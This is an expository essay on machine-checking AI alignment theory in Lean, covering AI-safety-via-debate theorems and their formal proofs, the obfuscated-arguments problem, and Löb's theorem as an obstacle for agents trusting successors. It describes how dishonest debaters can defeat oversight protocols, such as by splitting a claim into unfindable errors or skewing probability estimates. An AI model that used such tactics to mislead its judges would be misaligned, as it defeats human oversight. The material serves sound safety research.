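# Which results in AI alignment theory are precise enough for a computer to check

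## What a proof assistant checks and what it needs from a theorem

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them. Much of the work on it is experimental, but a smaller body of theory tries to prove general results about these systems, such as when a weak judge can rely on a debate between two stronger systems, or why agents with very different goals might all tend to gather power. Papers in this theory mix theorems with conjectures and prose arguments, and their formatting does not always distinguish between them.

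A proof assistant gives a fairly strict way to tell them apart. It is a program, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq, that mechanically checks proofs. People write the definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language. Lean now attracts most of the attention from mathematicians and AI companies. Leonardo de Moura developed its first version in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving code correct (Lance Fortnow, *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, Computational Complexity, 2026). The Lean FRO, a nonprofit with 20 engineers, has maintained it since 2023 (de Moura, *Lean*, lecture slides, 2026).

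### From definition to kernel

A development in Lean contains definitions of terms, a statement that uses those terms, and a proof of the statement. People usually write the proof using tactics, which are short commands that build a complete record of the reasoning, called the "proof term". A small program called the kernel then accepts or rejects the proof term. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, notes from an MIT lecture, put the reference kernel at roughly 8,000 lines of code. Tactics, automation and language models are all outside the kernel and don't need to be reliable, because the kernel rejects a bad proof term regardless of what produced it. Other programmers have written their own kernels, including one in Rust, so a user who doubts a result can check the proof with a different kernel.

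The following complete development is adapted from an example in the same notes. It concerns the one-time pad, a cipher that combines each bit of a message with its own secret bit.

```lean
def encrypt : Bool → Bool → Bool
  | false, false => false
  | false, true  => true
  | true,  false => true
  | true,  true  => false

theorem decrypt_encrypt (message key : Bool) :
    encrypt (encrypt message key) key = message := by
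  cases message <;> cases key <;> rfl
```

The first line introduces a function, `encrypt`, that takes two truth values (the type `Bool`) and returns a third. The next four lines are its truth table, in which the output is `true` exactly when the inputs differ. If a row were missing, Lean would reject the definition. The `theorem` line names the result and introduces `message` and `key`. Nothing restricts either, so the theorem covers every message bit and every key bit. The part after the colon is the statement itself, that encrypting twice with the same key gives back the message.

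The proof starts after `:= by`. `cases message` splits it into two cases, one for each value of the message, and `cases key` splits each of those in two again. This leaves four equations, and `rfl` proves each one by computing both sides and comparing them. The symbol `<;>` applies the next command to every equation not yet proved.

If someone writes `sorry` in place of a proof, Lean accepts the file with a warning, and later theorems can use the result as if it were proved. The keyword uses a special axiom that, according to Lean's documentation, can prove anything, so a finished development contains no `sorry`.

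An author can also write `axiom` followed by a statement, and Lean will take the statement as given. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* describes one use for this, which is to explore the consequences of an idea before taking the time to prove it. But if an axiom is false, no theorem that depends on it can be trusted, and the kernel will not detect the problem. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom behind a theorem. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes three as standard and harmless. One makes logically equivalent propositions equal, one governs the construction of new objects by treating old ones as the same, and one picks an element from any nonempty collection. If `sorryAx` appears in the list, the proof is incomplete, possibly in a lemma several files away. Any other axiom in the list is an extra assumption that the proof depends on. For Freer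 and Subramanian's version of the one-time pad theorem, the command listed a single standard axiom.

In alignment theory, the disputed part of an argument is often an assumption about human judges or about how an agent reasons. An author could enter that assumption as an axiom and truthfully report that a computer had checked the rest.

### Notation, paper proofs and checked proofs

A claim written in mathematical notation can still be imprecise. For example, P(harm | deployment) < ε looks exact even if the writer hasn't said what the probability ranges over or which events count as harm. A rigorous proof on paper is much more precise because it defines its terms and its steps follow, at least for a reader who can fill in what the author skipped.

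Formalizing a proof shows how much its author skipped. *Complexity and Lean* (Fortnow, Computational Complexity, 2026) discusses the celebrated short proof of Lautemann's theorem, which concerns problems that randomized algorithms can solve quickly. The proof consists mainly of one formula and a probabilistic argument, and the AI model Claude could formalize the argument in Lean without much trouble. Even there, one step needs the inequality n^k · 2^(−n) < 1, which fails for small n, so short inputs require separate treatment. The main difficulty was showing that a computer can carry out a series of bitwise comparisons in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length), a step that Fortnow's own 2025 exposition had not mentioned. No complexity theorist doubts this, but proving it in Lean for a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, is very laborious.

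Lautemann's proof was correct, as is usual, but some published proofs are not. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) collects examples from the study of algorithms that learn by trial and error. In one, an erratum to a peer-reviewed paper showed that a major result was entirely wrong. In another, the second edition of a well-established textbook repaired a major gap in the first. A theorem is machine-checked when a proof assistant has accepted its complete proof, with every step filled in. That rules out errors of this kind, but the theorem may still be uninteresting or fail to say what its author meant.

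Writing a formal statement and proving it are also separate tasks, and *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a set of lecture notes, treats them as different problems for AI systems. Finding a proof means searching an enormous space of possible proofs, but the kernel checks each attempt, so a program can fail many times without a wrong proof being accepted. Writing the statement is a translation, and the kernel can't check whether it is faithful, because a valid proof of a mistranslated statement also passes. De Moura therefore expects AI to write proofs and even draft specifications, while a person still has to read the formal statement and confirm that it is the intended one.

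Lean's tools now separate stating a theorem from proving it. For proofs from an untrusted source, the reference manual recommends that a trusted party first write a "challenge" file containing the definitions and the theorem statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Someone else, or an AI system, then supplies the proof. A program called comparator checks that the submitted statement and the definitions it uses match the originals exactly, and that the proof relies only on permitted axioms.

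### What a theorem has to bring

A proof assistant can check a theorem only if every term in it is defined. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow introduces the P versus NP problem with the task of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, for which nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups. This explains the problem well, but it can't serve as a formal statement because "significantly faster" has no fixed meaning. The official version is defined in terms of polynomial time on a Turing machine, which a proof assistant can work with.

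The quantifiers ("for every", "there exists") also have to be explicit and in the right order. For example, 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some setting of n on-off switches meets a list of conditions that each involve three switches. The informal claim "3-SAT takes exponential time" can be read in two ways. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Fortnow states it in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), says that there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn), so the same c has to work for all algorithms. If the two quantifiers are swapped, each algorithm can have its own c, and the claim is weaker. It would still be true if there were an endless series of better algorithms whose constants shrink towards zero, but the original hypothesis would be false.

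A formal theorem must also state the hypotheses that a textbook leaves to context. For example, the derivative of x^p is p·x^(p−1), but the square root (p = 1/2) has no derivative at zero, so the careful version of the rule in Lean's library requires that x ≠ 0 or p ≥ 1.

Finally, the theorem needs its prerequisites in a library. For Lean this mostly means Mathlib, a single collection of machine-checked mathematics that volunteers maintain and any project can build on. Freer and Subramanian counted 266,437 theorems and 127,144 definitions in March 2026, from 772 contributors. By July there were 283,067 theorems, according to *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*. The library still has large gaps, and a missing prerequisite can take more work than the theorem that needs it, particularly when it has missing prerequisites of its own. One team wrote over 43,000 lines of Lean to prove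 de Finetti's theorem, a classical result about random sequences, and spent most of its effort on the supporting theory. After such a project, the team can add the general-purpose parts to Mathlib for others to use.

### Four grades

Claims fall into four grades under these requirements. The examples all concern Q-learning, a standard method in which a program learns by trial and error how valuable each action is in each situation.

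1. Checked: a proof assistant has accepted a proof of the result. Zhang proved in Lean that Q-learning on a finite problem converges to the correct values with probability one, provided that its corrections shrink over time like 1/(t+2)^ν for some ν between 2/3 and 1.
2. Statable now: existing libraries are enough to define every notion in the result with modest work. The same theorem with ν equal to 1 was in this position when Zhang finished, and Zhang expected its formalization to be straightforward.
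3. Precise but lacking prerequisites: the result is exact on paper, but it rests on mathematics that no library yet contains. Zhang put the older convergence theorems here, which compare the algorithm with the solution of a differential equation, because Mathlib had very few results about such equations.
4. Informal: the claim has no agreed mathematical statement. "Q-learning copes well with large problems" is an example, at least until someone settles what "large" and "well" mean.

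Each claim is graded separately, so one paper can contain all four grades. A grade doesn't measure truth or importance. An unproved conjecture can be statable now, and an informal claim may be both correct and the most important sentence in its paper. Grades can change over time. Claims leave the third grade as people do the work of extending the libraries. A claim can leave the fourth only if somebody chooses a definition and other people accept it.

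### What proofs cost in late 2026

Formalising proofs now takes much less human labour. In 2023 Terence Tao and a group of volunteers took about three weeks to check the proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture in Lean, which was considered remarkably fast. Zhang's project took three months of part-time work, and in November 2025 Zhang thought that language models could not have done it with little human help. In February 2026 a project on the densest packing of spheres in eight dimensions merged an AI-generated contribution of more than 50,000 lines that contained no `sorry`.

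By the autumn, AI systems were producing both new mathematics and its formal proofs. On September 8, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, with the results fully formulated in Lean. On October 26, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a Lean proof. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), Anthropic's model had found its algorithm ten days earlier, using 14 million output tokens and no human input.

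On November 24, OpenAI released a 111-page proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. Maier notes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that part of the argument is machine-checked. The theorem's lower bound is a good example of an explicit statement: for every n ≥ 2, multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting multiplications by constants. According to 凤凰网's *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's repository then held 730 manuscripts in 375 series, with about 42% of the main results formalized, and the selected results had taken an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation each.

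So more than half of those results still had no formal version, presumably in part because prerequisites were missing. That obstacle is shrinking, though. Fortnow wrote the post on Lautemann's theorem to explain why complexity results were so hard to formalize, and gave as an example OpenAI's theorem that coin-flipping does not help algorithms with very little memory. He later added that readers should maybe ignore the whole post, because OpenAI had released a Lean proof of that theorem.

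Most of the remaining questions about the Exponential Time Hypothesis were about how the theorems were stated. OpenAI's Lean theorem gives a slightly slower algorithm than its paper does, although either one is fast enough to refute the hypothesis. Both companies' Lean files measured time on an abstract machine, while the papers used a model closer to an ordinary computer. On November 6, Carlos Toledo, an independent researcher working with Claude, reported closing that gap. Toledo noted that people still have to judge by reading whether the Lean definition of the hypothesis matches the textbook one, since no further proof could settle it.

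The reading is short because the hypothesis has had an exact definition since 1999. Many terms in alignment theory have no comparable definition. Once a claim is stated precisely, a long proof is less and less of an obstacle, and an AI system may well supply one within days. But the system needs a precise statement to work from, so for much of alignment theory, whether a computer can check a claim now depends more on how precisely it is stated than on how long its proof is.

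## Debate: a safety theorem already checked in Lean

Debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems whose work is too complex for people to check directly. Two systems argue over a question in front of a human judge, and training rewards whichever one the judge picks. Proponents hope that honest answers win, because an opponent can show the judge the flaw in a dishonest one. Researchers have proved several theorems about idealized versions of debate, and one of them has had a Lean proof since 2023.

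### The 2018 game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the game. Two debaters see a question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A judge then decides who wins. The game is zero-sum. After training, a user can read just the opening answer and skip the debate.

To get a theorem, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H that reads the debate and outputs 1 or 0. Alice, the first debater, wants a 1 and Bob wants a 0. Both have unlimited computing power. If Alice makes one statement x about the question q and Bob can't reply, Alice can win exactly when ∃x. H(q, x) = 1. Debates of this kind cover NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. If Bob may reply with y, Alice needs a statement that survives every reply, so the condition becomes ∃x ∀y. H(q, x, y) =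 1. Each further turn adds a quantifier:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time. It contains NP and problems that seem much harder, such as perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. By a textbook theorem, every yes-or-no problem in PSPACE has the form above for some polynomial-time H and a polynomial number of quantifiers. With that H as the judge, optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer, which proves the 2018 theorem.

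A short debate can settle a huge computation, such as counting primes. Suppose Alice states how many primes are below 2^n and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits it again, and after about n rounds they are arguing over a single number, which H can test for primality.

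The paper's most important claim is that lying in the debate game is harder than refuting a lie. Although it is set apart from the text under the heading "Claim", it is not a theorem. Irving and colleagues treat it as an empirical question whose answer may vary between settings. If it holds, they hope that in every Nash equilibrium, where neither debater can gain by changing strategy alone, both would try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. They also hope that ordinary training methods would find approximate equilibria and stay near them, and that the debaters would be about as capable as systems trained without any safety measures.

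The PSPACE theorem gives little support to any of this, because it concerds perfect players, who can find any flaw without effort. The 2018 paper itself calls the complexity results "analogies only". *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026), a game-theoretic analysis, objects that the 2018 paper mentions the zero-sum game but neither formalizes nor analyzes it. The objection is fair for the game with a human judge, but the version with H is exact.

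### Doubly efficient debate

Real AI systems have limited computing power, so an honest debater that needs exponential time to answer a lie will lose in practice. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) therefore requires the honest debater to win using only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

They also changed how human judgement enters the model, representing it as an oracle O, a black box that takes a question written in bits and returns 1 or 0. An oracle machine M is a Turing machine that can consult O in a single step. M represents a set of instructions, some of which require human judgement. The paper's example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn, in which one instruction is to exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. The transcript of M is the list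 of bits it writes, one for each of its T steps.

A debate protocol consists of an honest Alice, an honest Bob and a verifier V, which represents the judge. It has two guarantees:

- Completeness c: if the correct answer is yes, V outputs 1 with probability at least c when the honest Alice plays against any opponent.
- Soundness s: if the correct answer is no, V outputs 1 with probability at most s when any opponent plays against the honest Bob.

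The definition requires c > 1/2 > s. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result then makes errors as rare as anyone wants.

If O always gives the same answer to the same question, the protocol is short. Alice writes out the whole transcript, Bob points to one step that is supposedly wrong, and V checks that step with at most one query. But people disagree with one another, so the main theorem uses a stochastic oracle, which answers 1 with some fixed probability for each question. Small errors in these probabilities can now add up over a long computation, and the theorem needs a condition to limit them. M is K-Lipschitz at O if, for every other oracle O′ and every input x,

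|P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O′(x) = 1]| < K · max_z |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|

Here M^O is M running with oracle O, and z ranges over the possible questions. In words, if no answer's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final output changes by less than Kδ. Suppose M outputs 1 only if people answer yes to all of T different questions. If each yes is certain, lowering the probability of every yes by 1% lowers the probability that M outputs 1 by nearly T% when T is small, so K is about T. A majority vote is much less sensitive. If people answer yes to each question with probability 2/3, that probability has to drop by nearly 1/6 before it affects the result of a large vote, so K is roughly 6.

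Theorem 6.2 applies to any problem that a K-Lipschitz oracle machine decides correctly with probability above 2/3, in time T and with queries of length l. Any such problem has a debate protocol with completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5. The honest debaters run in time O(K²T log T), and the verifier runs in time O(K² + l log T) and makes O(K²) queries to the oracle.

The protocol rebuilds the transcript one bit at a time, with a tolerance that depends on d = ⌈150K⌉. Round t works as follows:

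1. Alice announces p̂, an estimate of the probability that the next bit is 1 given the bits so far.
2. Alice and Bob each pick a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's choice. They add the numbers and drop the whole part. The result is uniformly random if at least one of them is honest.
3. If the result is at most p̂, the next bit is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
4. Bob can stop the debate. An honest Bob does so if its own estimate differs from p̂ by at least 1/(2d).
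5. If Bob stops, V samples the disputed bit r = 192d² log 100 times, using the oracle if the bit is an oracle answer. V rejects Alice's claim if the average differs from p̂ by at least 1/(4d), and accepts it otherwise.

If Bob never stops the debate, V outputs the last bit. In the caffeine review, Alice might announce that 3/4 of people would see a clear flaw in a particular study. If Bob objects, V asks human raters that one question and compares 3/4 with the share who see a clear flaw.

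The soundness bound is the sum of four error terms. The machine can wrongly output 1 with probability up to 1/3. By the Lipschitz condition, errors too small to catch add at most K/d ≤ 1/150. Allowances for unlucky samples add 1/25 and 1/50. The four terms total exactly 2/5.

For K = 1, d is 150 and r is 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 19.9 million queries. This number doesn't depend on T, so a computation with a trillion steps needs no more human judgements than one with a thousand. But a person could follow the machine directly with at most T judgements, so debate reduces the number of judgements only when the computation would otherwise need more than about 20 million. The majority vote with K = 6 would need 36 times as many queries, about 716 million. The constants are loose, and Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper standard bound on sampling error, would cut r to about 3.3 million for K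 = 1. The theorem shows how the number of queries grows, but its constants are far from practical.

### What the Lean proof covers

In November 2023, Irving announced a Lean 4 proof of Theorem 6.2 on the Lean community's chat server. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, called the theorem fairly simple and fun to formalize, and said the main purpose was to learn Lean 4.

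The development uses two monads. A monad lets a programmer write a random or interactive procedure as an ordinary sequence of steps. `Prob` represents a probability distribution with finitely many possible outcomes, so an expectation is a finite sum and always exists. Mathlib's type for discrete distributions allows infinitely many outcomes, and an expectation over those may not exist, so proofs must repeatedly show that each function is integrable. Irving found these side conditions annoying enough to write a new type. `Comp` represents a computation that can sample from a `Prob` or query an oracle. The computation can't look inside the oracle, so Lean can count the queries, and a label on each query records which player made it.

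The Lean protocol takes its random numbers from a trusted source, whereas in the paper the two debaters generate them together. Its constants also differ from the paper's, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers who are unsure to "trust the formalized constants". Soundness also has a different meaning in Lean. When the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked about "completeness 3/5 and soundness 3/5", Irving explained that both numbers are probabilities of success. If an honest Bob wins with probability 3/5, V outputs 1 with probability 2/5, which agrees with the paper.

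*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the repository's page on Lean's package index, Reservoir, describes what the proof covers. The Lean theorem establishes correctness, meaning that the honest player wins often enough. A separate file covers how many oracle queries each player makes. The proof measures time only in oracle queries and ignores memory, so it covers the O(K²) bound on human judgements but not the paper's running times. The Lean definition of the Lipschitz condition lets fewer things vary than the paper's does, which makes the theorem slightly stronger.

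The two versions also represent the computation differently, and the paper's version has a gap. In the code that Irving posted, a debate runs for a given number of steps, with no Turing machine. At every step the players receive the whole list of bits so far, so no two steps have the same query. In the paper, M can send the oracle the same query many times.

Suppose a program asks one question 20 million times, and people say yes half the time. It outputs 1 only if the last 10 million answers contain at least 3,162 more yeses than the first 10 million. This happens about 8% of the time, so the correct answer is no. The program meets the Lipschitz condition with K = 1, because a different oracle would affect both halves equally. A dishonest Alice can announce a probability that is 1/1,200 too low in the first half and 1/1,200 too high in the second. V tolerates errors of up to 1/600, so if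 Bob stops the debate, Alice nearly always wins. If Bob lets it continue, the second half gets about 16,700 more yeses than the first on average, and V almost certainly outputs 1.

The paper's proof assumes that one altered oracle can account for all of Alice's estimates. No oracle can do that here, because Alice gives two probabilities for the same question. In the Lean model, the two halves contain different questions, so the program's K is in the thousands and the theorem correctly gives no savings. Another protocol may still achieve the paper's bounds, but the published one fails to achieve them for some machines the theorem covers.

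### Obfuscated arguments

In doubly efficient debate, Alice must write out a full argument that a person could in principle check step by step. A recursive debate like the one about counting primes is much shorter, because Alice expands only the part that Bob challenges. But recursive debate has a weakness called the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it arose in experiments. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into hard pieces, so that both sides know there is an error but neither can find it.

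For example, let x be the product of two large secret primes. A fast test shows that x is not prime, but no known fast method finds its factors. Alice claims that x is prime. To support this, she divides the numbers from 2 to x − 1 into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that some interval contains a factor but can't tell which, so he loses the debate.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed Bob's task. Alice still splits the claim into q subclaims, but Bob only assigns a probability to each. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and splits it further. After d levels, a human judges the last claim. At each level, Alice earns a reward if Bob's new estimates disagree with his previous one in the direction she predicted. If one of q subclaims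 is false and nobody can find it, Bob gives each a 1/q chance of being false, and Alice has almost nothing to gain by challenging any of them.

The honest Alice needs an argument that doesn't depend on tiny changes in these probabilities. A step of the argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. If 2/3 of studies show that a drug works, the claim that most studies show this is stable with ρ = 4. Reversing the majority takes errors in a quarter of the positive studies. If that quarter is chosen at random, each positive study is wrong with probability 1/4 and the conclusion is wrong with probability 1. In a mathematical proof, one false step can make the conclusion wrong. If the error is equally likely to be in any of q steps, each step is wrong with probability 1/q, so ρ = q.

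Under the main theorem, an honest Alice can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on most questions if her argument is stable and she can answer all its subclaims. For any Alice, there is also a Bob with moderately more computing power who keeps her average payoff to at most P[Alice is correct]/ρ^(d+1) + η, though Bob needs more computation to make η smaller. This second guarantee doesn't require stability, so an unstable argument can make a correct answer lose but doesn't help a wrong one win. Low stability also slows training because the payoff at stake is small (1/4,096 when ρ = 4 and d = 5).

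The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong. That preprint defined stability through conditional probabilities, while the corrected version of July 2026 uses the separate probability of each subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit three coauthors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, with finding and fixing the error. According to the acknowledgments, Lean also exposed gaps in Irving's understanding of earlier versions of the proof, but the paper reports no finished Lean proof.

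### Fewer queries and a single prover

Two papers from 2026 study how little a judge needs to check. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits that the judge must read from the input and the debate. Suppose a circuit with s logic gates computes the answer. One debater, Alice, writes down the output of every gate, and the other, Bob, points to one that is wrong. The judge reads the gate's address, its two inputs and its output, which takes log₂ s + 3 bits. The paper uses this to show that the problems that need only O(log n) bits for inputs of length n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a polynomial-length hint for each input length.

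The theorem bounds the number of queries by O(log n), with a constant that depends on the problem. The paper's figure of about 20 queries for a million-bit input, regardless of how hard the problem is, leaves out that constant, since 20 is just log₂ of a million. If the circuit has a trillion gates, the bound is 43 queries. The debaters again have unlimited computing power, so this result doesn't address obfuscated arguments.

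In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) drop the second debater, objecting that debate relies on two equally able systems, one of which is truthful. For ordinary computations, a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the correct answer to any problem in PSPACE, but this classical theorem fails when the computation can consult a black box such as human judgement. No single-prover method can work efficiently for every such computation, because the verifier would have to check every answer from the black box if one wrong answer could change the result.

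Chen and colleagues therefore assume either that the computation is robust, meaning that changing a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the output, or that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. One of their protocols needs O(1/ε) queries in the robust case, and another needs only one query in the polynomial case. Both are secure only against provers that run in polynomial time. Robustness plays much the same role as the Lipschitz condition and ρ-stability do in debate, because in each case checking a few human judgements is enough only if the conclusion doesn't depend on all of them.

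### Complexity theory in proof assistants

The Lean debate proof avoided complexity classes, but most of the other theorems would need them or something similar. Proof assistants already have some of this material. Mathlib defines several kinds of Turing machine and polynomial-time computation. Frank Balbach has proved the Cook–Levin theorem, which identifies a hardest problem in NP, in Isabelle, and Lennard Gäher and Fabian Kunze have proved it in Rocq. OpenAI's Lean theorem about algorithms with very little memory requires a definition of memory-bounded computation, and defining PSPACE requires changing only the bound.

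Work on interactive proofs has mostly been for cryptography. For example, Azucena Garvía Bosshard, Jonathan Bootle and Christoph Sprenger used Isabelle to verify the sumcheck protocol, which is the main ingredient of the classical single-prover theorem for PSPACE. As with Lautemann's theorem, the laborious part of a debate proof would probably be showing that particular machines run within their time limits.

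### Human judges and training

An oracle is a poor model of a person in some respects. It answers each question with a fixed probability, independently of earlier answers, and in the theorems, those probabilities count as the truth. People get tired, can be persuaded, and are sometimes wrong in the same direction. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) looks for assumptions about such errors that are plausible in advance and could be verified by experiments. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai questioned whether anyone could measure the assumed error rate ε, since many important questions have no independent source of correct answers. K and ρ are also hard to measure. Each has an exact definition, but nobody can compute it for a real policy question without first writing the whole argument as a machine.

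The theorems also concern which strategies exist or what happens at equilibrium, and training may not find those strategies or reach that equilibrium. Standard algorithms for learning to play a repeated game need computation that grows with the number of possible moves, which makes them impractical when a move is a paragraph of text. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies algorithms that avoid this by calling an oracle, which stands for access to an AI system. For prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that Alice always trains against a nearly optimal opponent. This is reasonable, but no theorem shows that a neural network trained this way reaches the equilibrium.

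### Grades

| Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic debate is correct, in the Lean model | Checked | The proof covers correctness, with query counts in a separate file |
| Theorem 6.2 as published, with running times | Statable now | The published protocol fails for some machines that repeat a question |
| Optimal debate decides PSPACE | Statable now | A proof needs the textbook theorem on quantified formulas |
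| Prover-estimator debate rewards correct answers | Statable now | Everything is finite, but someone must replace each O(·) with explicit constants |
| A judge needs at most log₂ s + 3 bits | Statable now | The statement needs only circuits and quantifiers |
| One prover suffices for robust computations | Precise but lacking prerequisites | The proofs use specialized interactive proofs and cryptography that the main libraries lack |
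| Lying is harder than refuting a lie | Informal | "Harder" has no agreed measure for human judges |
| Training produces honest debaters | Informal | No agreed model covers both the training process and the judges |

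## Löb's theorem and agents that must trust their successors

An AI system may have to judge another AI system, most obviously when it writes the next version of its own software. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, studied this problem in the 2010s. MIRI's *New report* (2015) is about "Vingean reflection", the institute's name for reasoning about future versions that may be far more intelligent than the current one.

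An agent "tiles" if it is willing to build successors that keep its important properties, so that the pattern can repeat indefinitely. The first research on tiling studied agents that act only on mathematical proofs, and found that a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 was an obstacle.

### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal theory that can express facts about whole numbers, such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard theory of them. A proof in T is a finite string of symbols, and a number can encode it. T can therefore express the sentence "T has a proof of φ", which logicians write as □φ. If T is strong enough, three "derivability conditions" hold:

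1. If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
2. T proves □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ).
3. T proves □φ → □□φ.

The diagonal lemma also makes self-reference possible. For any property of sentences that T can express, there is a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to "ψ has this property".

Löb's theorem says that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. In other words, T can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ. To see why, suppose that T proves □φ → φ. T then proves each of these lines:

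1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), for some sentence ψ, by the diagonal lemma.
2. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), from line 1 and condition 1.
3. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from line 2, using condition 2 twice.
4. □ψ → □□ψ, by condition 3.
5. □ψ → □φ, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □ψ → φ, from line 5 and the assumption.
7. ψ, from lines 1 and 6.
8. □ψ, from line 7 and condition 1.
9. φ, from lines 6 and 8.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which φ is a contradiction, written ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ then means that T is consistent, so if T proves its own consistency, T also proves a contradiction.

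### The Löbian obstacle

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) applies the theorem to an agent with a goal G, such as keeping a reactor below a certain temperature. The agent performs an action only after proving in T that the action leads to G. One of its options is to build a successor that follows the same rule and also uses T.

The agent must first prove that building the successor leads to G. It can't simply predict what the successor will do, because a successor whose every move it could predict would be of little use. It has to reason from the successor's design. Let b be the sentence that the successor performs a particular action:

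1. The successor performs the action only if it has a proof of b → G, so b implies □(b → G).
2. If b → G is provable, then it is true.
3. So if the successor performs the action, G holds.

The second line is □(b → G) → (b → G), and the agent needs it for every action the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, T proves it only for actions where T already proves b → G. The agent could check each action in advance, but then it would be doing the successor's thinking. If the designers add the missing principle to T as an axiom, Löb's theorem applies to the enlarged theory, which then proves every sentence. An agent using that theory could prove that any action, even a disastrous one, leads to G.

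Only the appeal to Löb's theorem is mathematics. The rest of the argument depends on how Yudkowsky and Herreshoff chose to model the agent:

- It requires certainty before it acts.
- T can express its goal as a sentence.
- Parent and successor use the same theory.
- The parent knows the successor's rule but not its individual actions.

Changing one of these choices can remove the obstacle, though sometimes with a drawback. Suppose the parent uses a stronger theory T₁, which is T plus the axiom □φ → φ for every φ, where □ still refers to proofs in T. This parent can approve a successor that uses T. In the same way, a parent that uses T₂ can approve a successor that uses T₁, and so on. But each successor uses a weaker theory than its parent. If the first agent uses T₁₀, its tenth successor uses plain T and can't approve an eleventh in this way.

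Another choice is to restrict the environment. Soares (2014) showed in *Tiling agents in causal graphs* that certain proof-based agents can license successors similar to themselves when the world is a causal graph with a specific structure. The agent can also give up certainty. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents tile, according to Demski's *Understanding Trust* (2025). Demski sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of an action's outcomes. Logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical claims, also have a form of trust in their future beliefs.

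### Incompleteness and provability logic in Lean

A computer can easily check the nine-line proof above. Showing that a real theory such as PA satisfies the derivability conditions is laborious, especially for the third, □φ → □□φ. Proving it requires carrying out arguments about formulas and proofs, encoded as numbers, within the theory itself.

Several earlier projects avoided some of this work. Natarajan Shankar began the field in 1986 with a proof of the first incompleteness theorem, which says that any reasonable theory of arithmetic leaves some sentence neither proved nor refuted. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) recounts that Russell O'Connor's development assumed as axioms several facts needed for the second theorem. Lawrence Paulson proved the second theorem fully in Isabelle, but for a theory of finite sets instead of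 arithmetic.

Bailitis, Kirst and Forster (2025), in *Löb’s Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq*, extended Paulson's work to Löb's theorem with about 100 lines of Isabelle and no extra axioms. In Rocq, they tried a shortcut, assuming a form of Church's thesis under which PA has a formula for every function on whole numbers that Rocq can define. This was enough for the diagonal lemma and the first incompleteness theorem, but too weak for Löb's theorem. For the function that adds one, for example, the assumption guarantees that PA proves the formula correct at each particular number, but not that a single proof in PA shows it correct for all numbers. The derivability conditions need general statements of that kind. The Rocq version of Löb's theorem therefore assumes the three conditions, so it checks the nine-line argument but omits the proofs of the conditions, which are most of the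 work.

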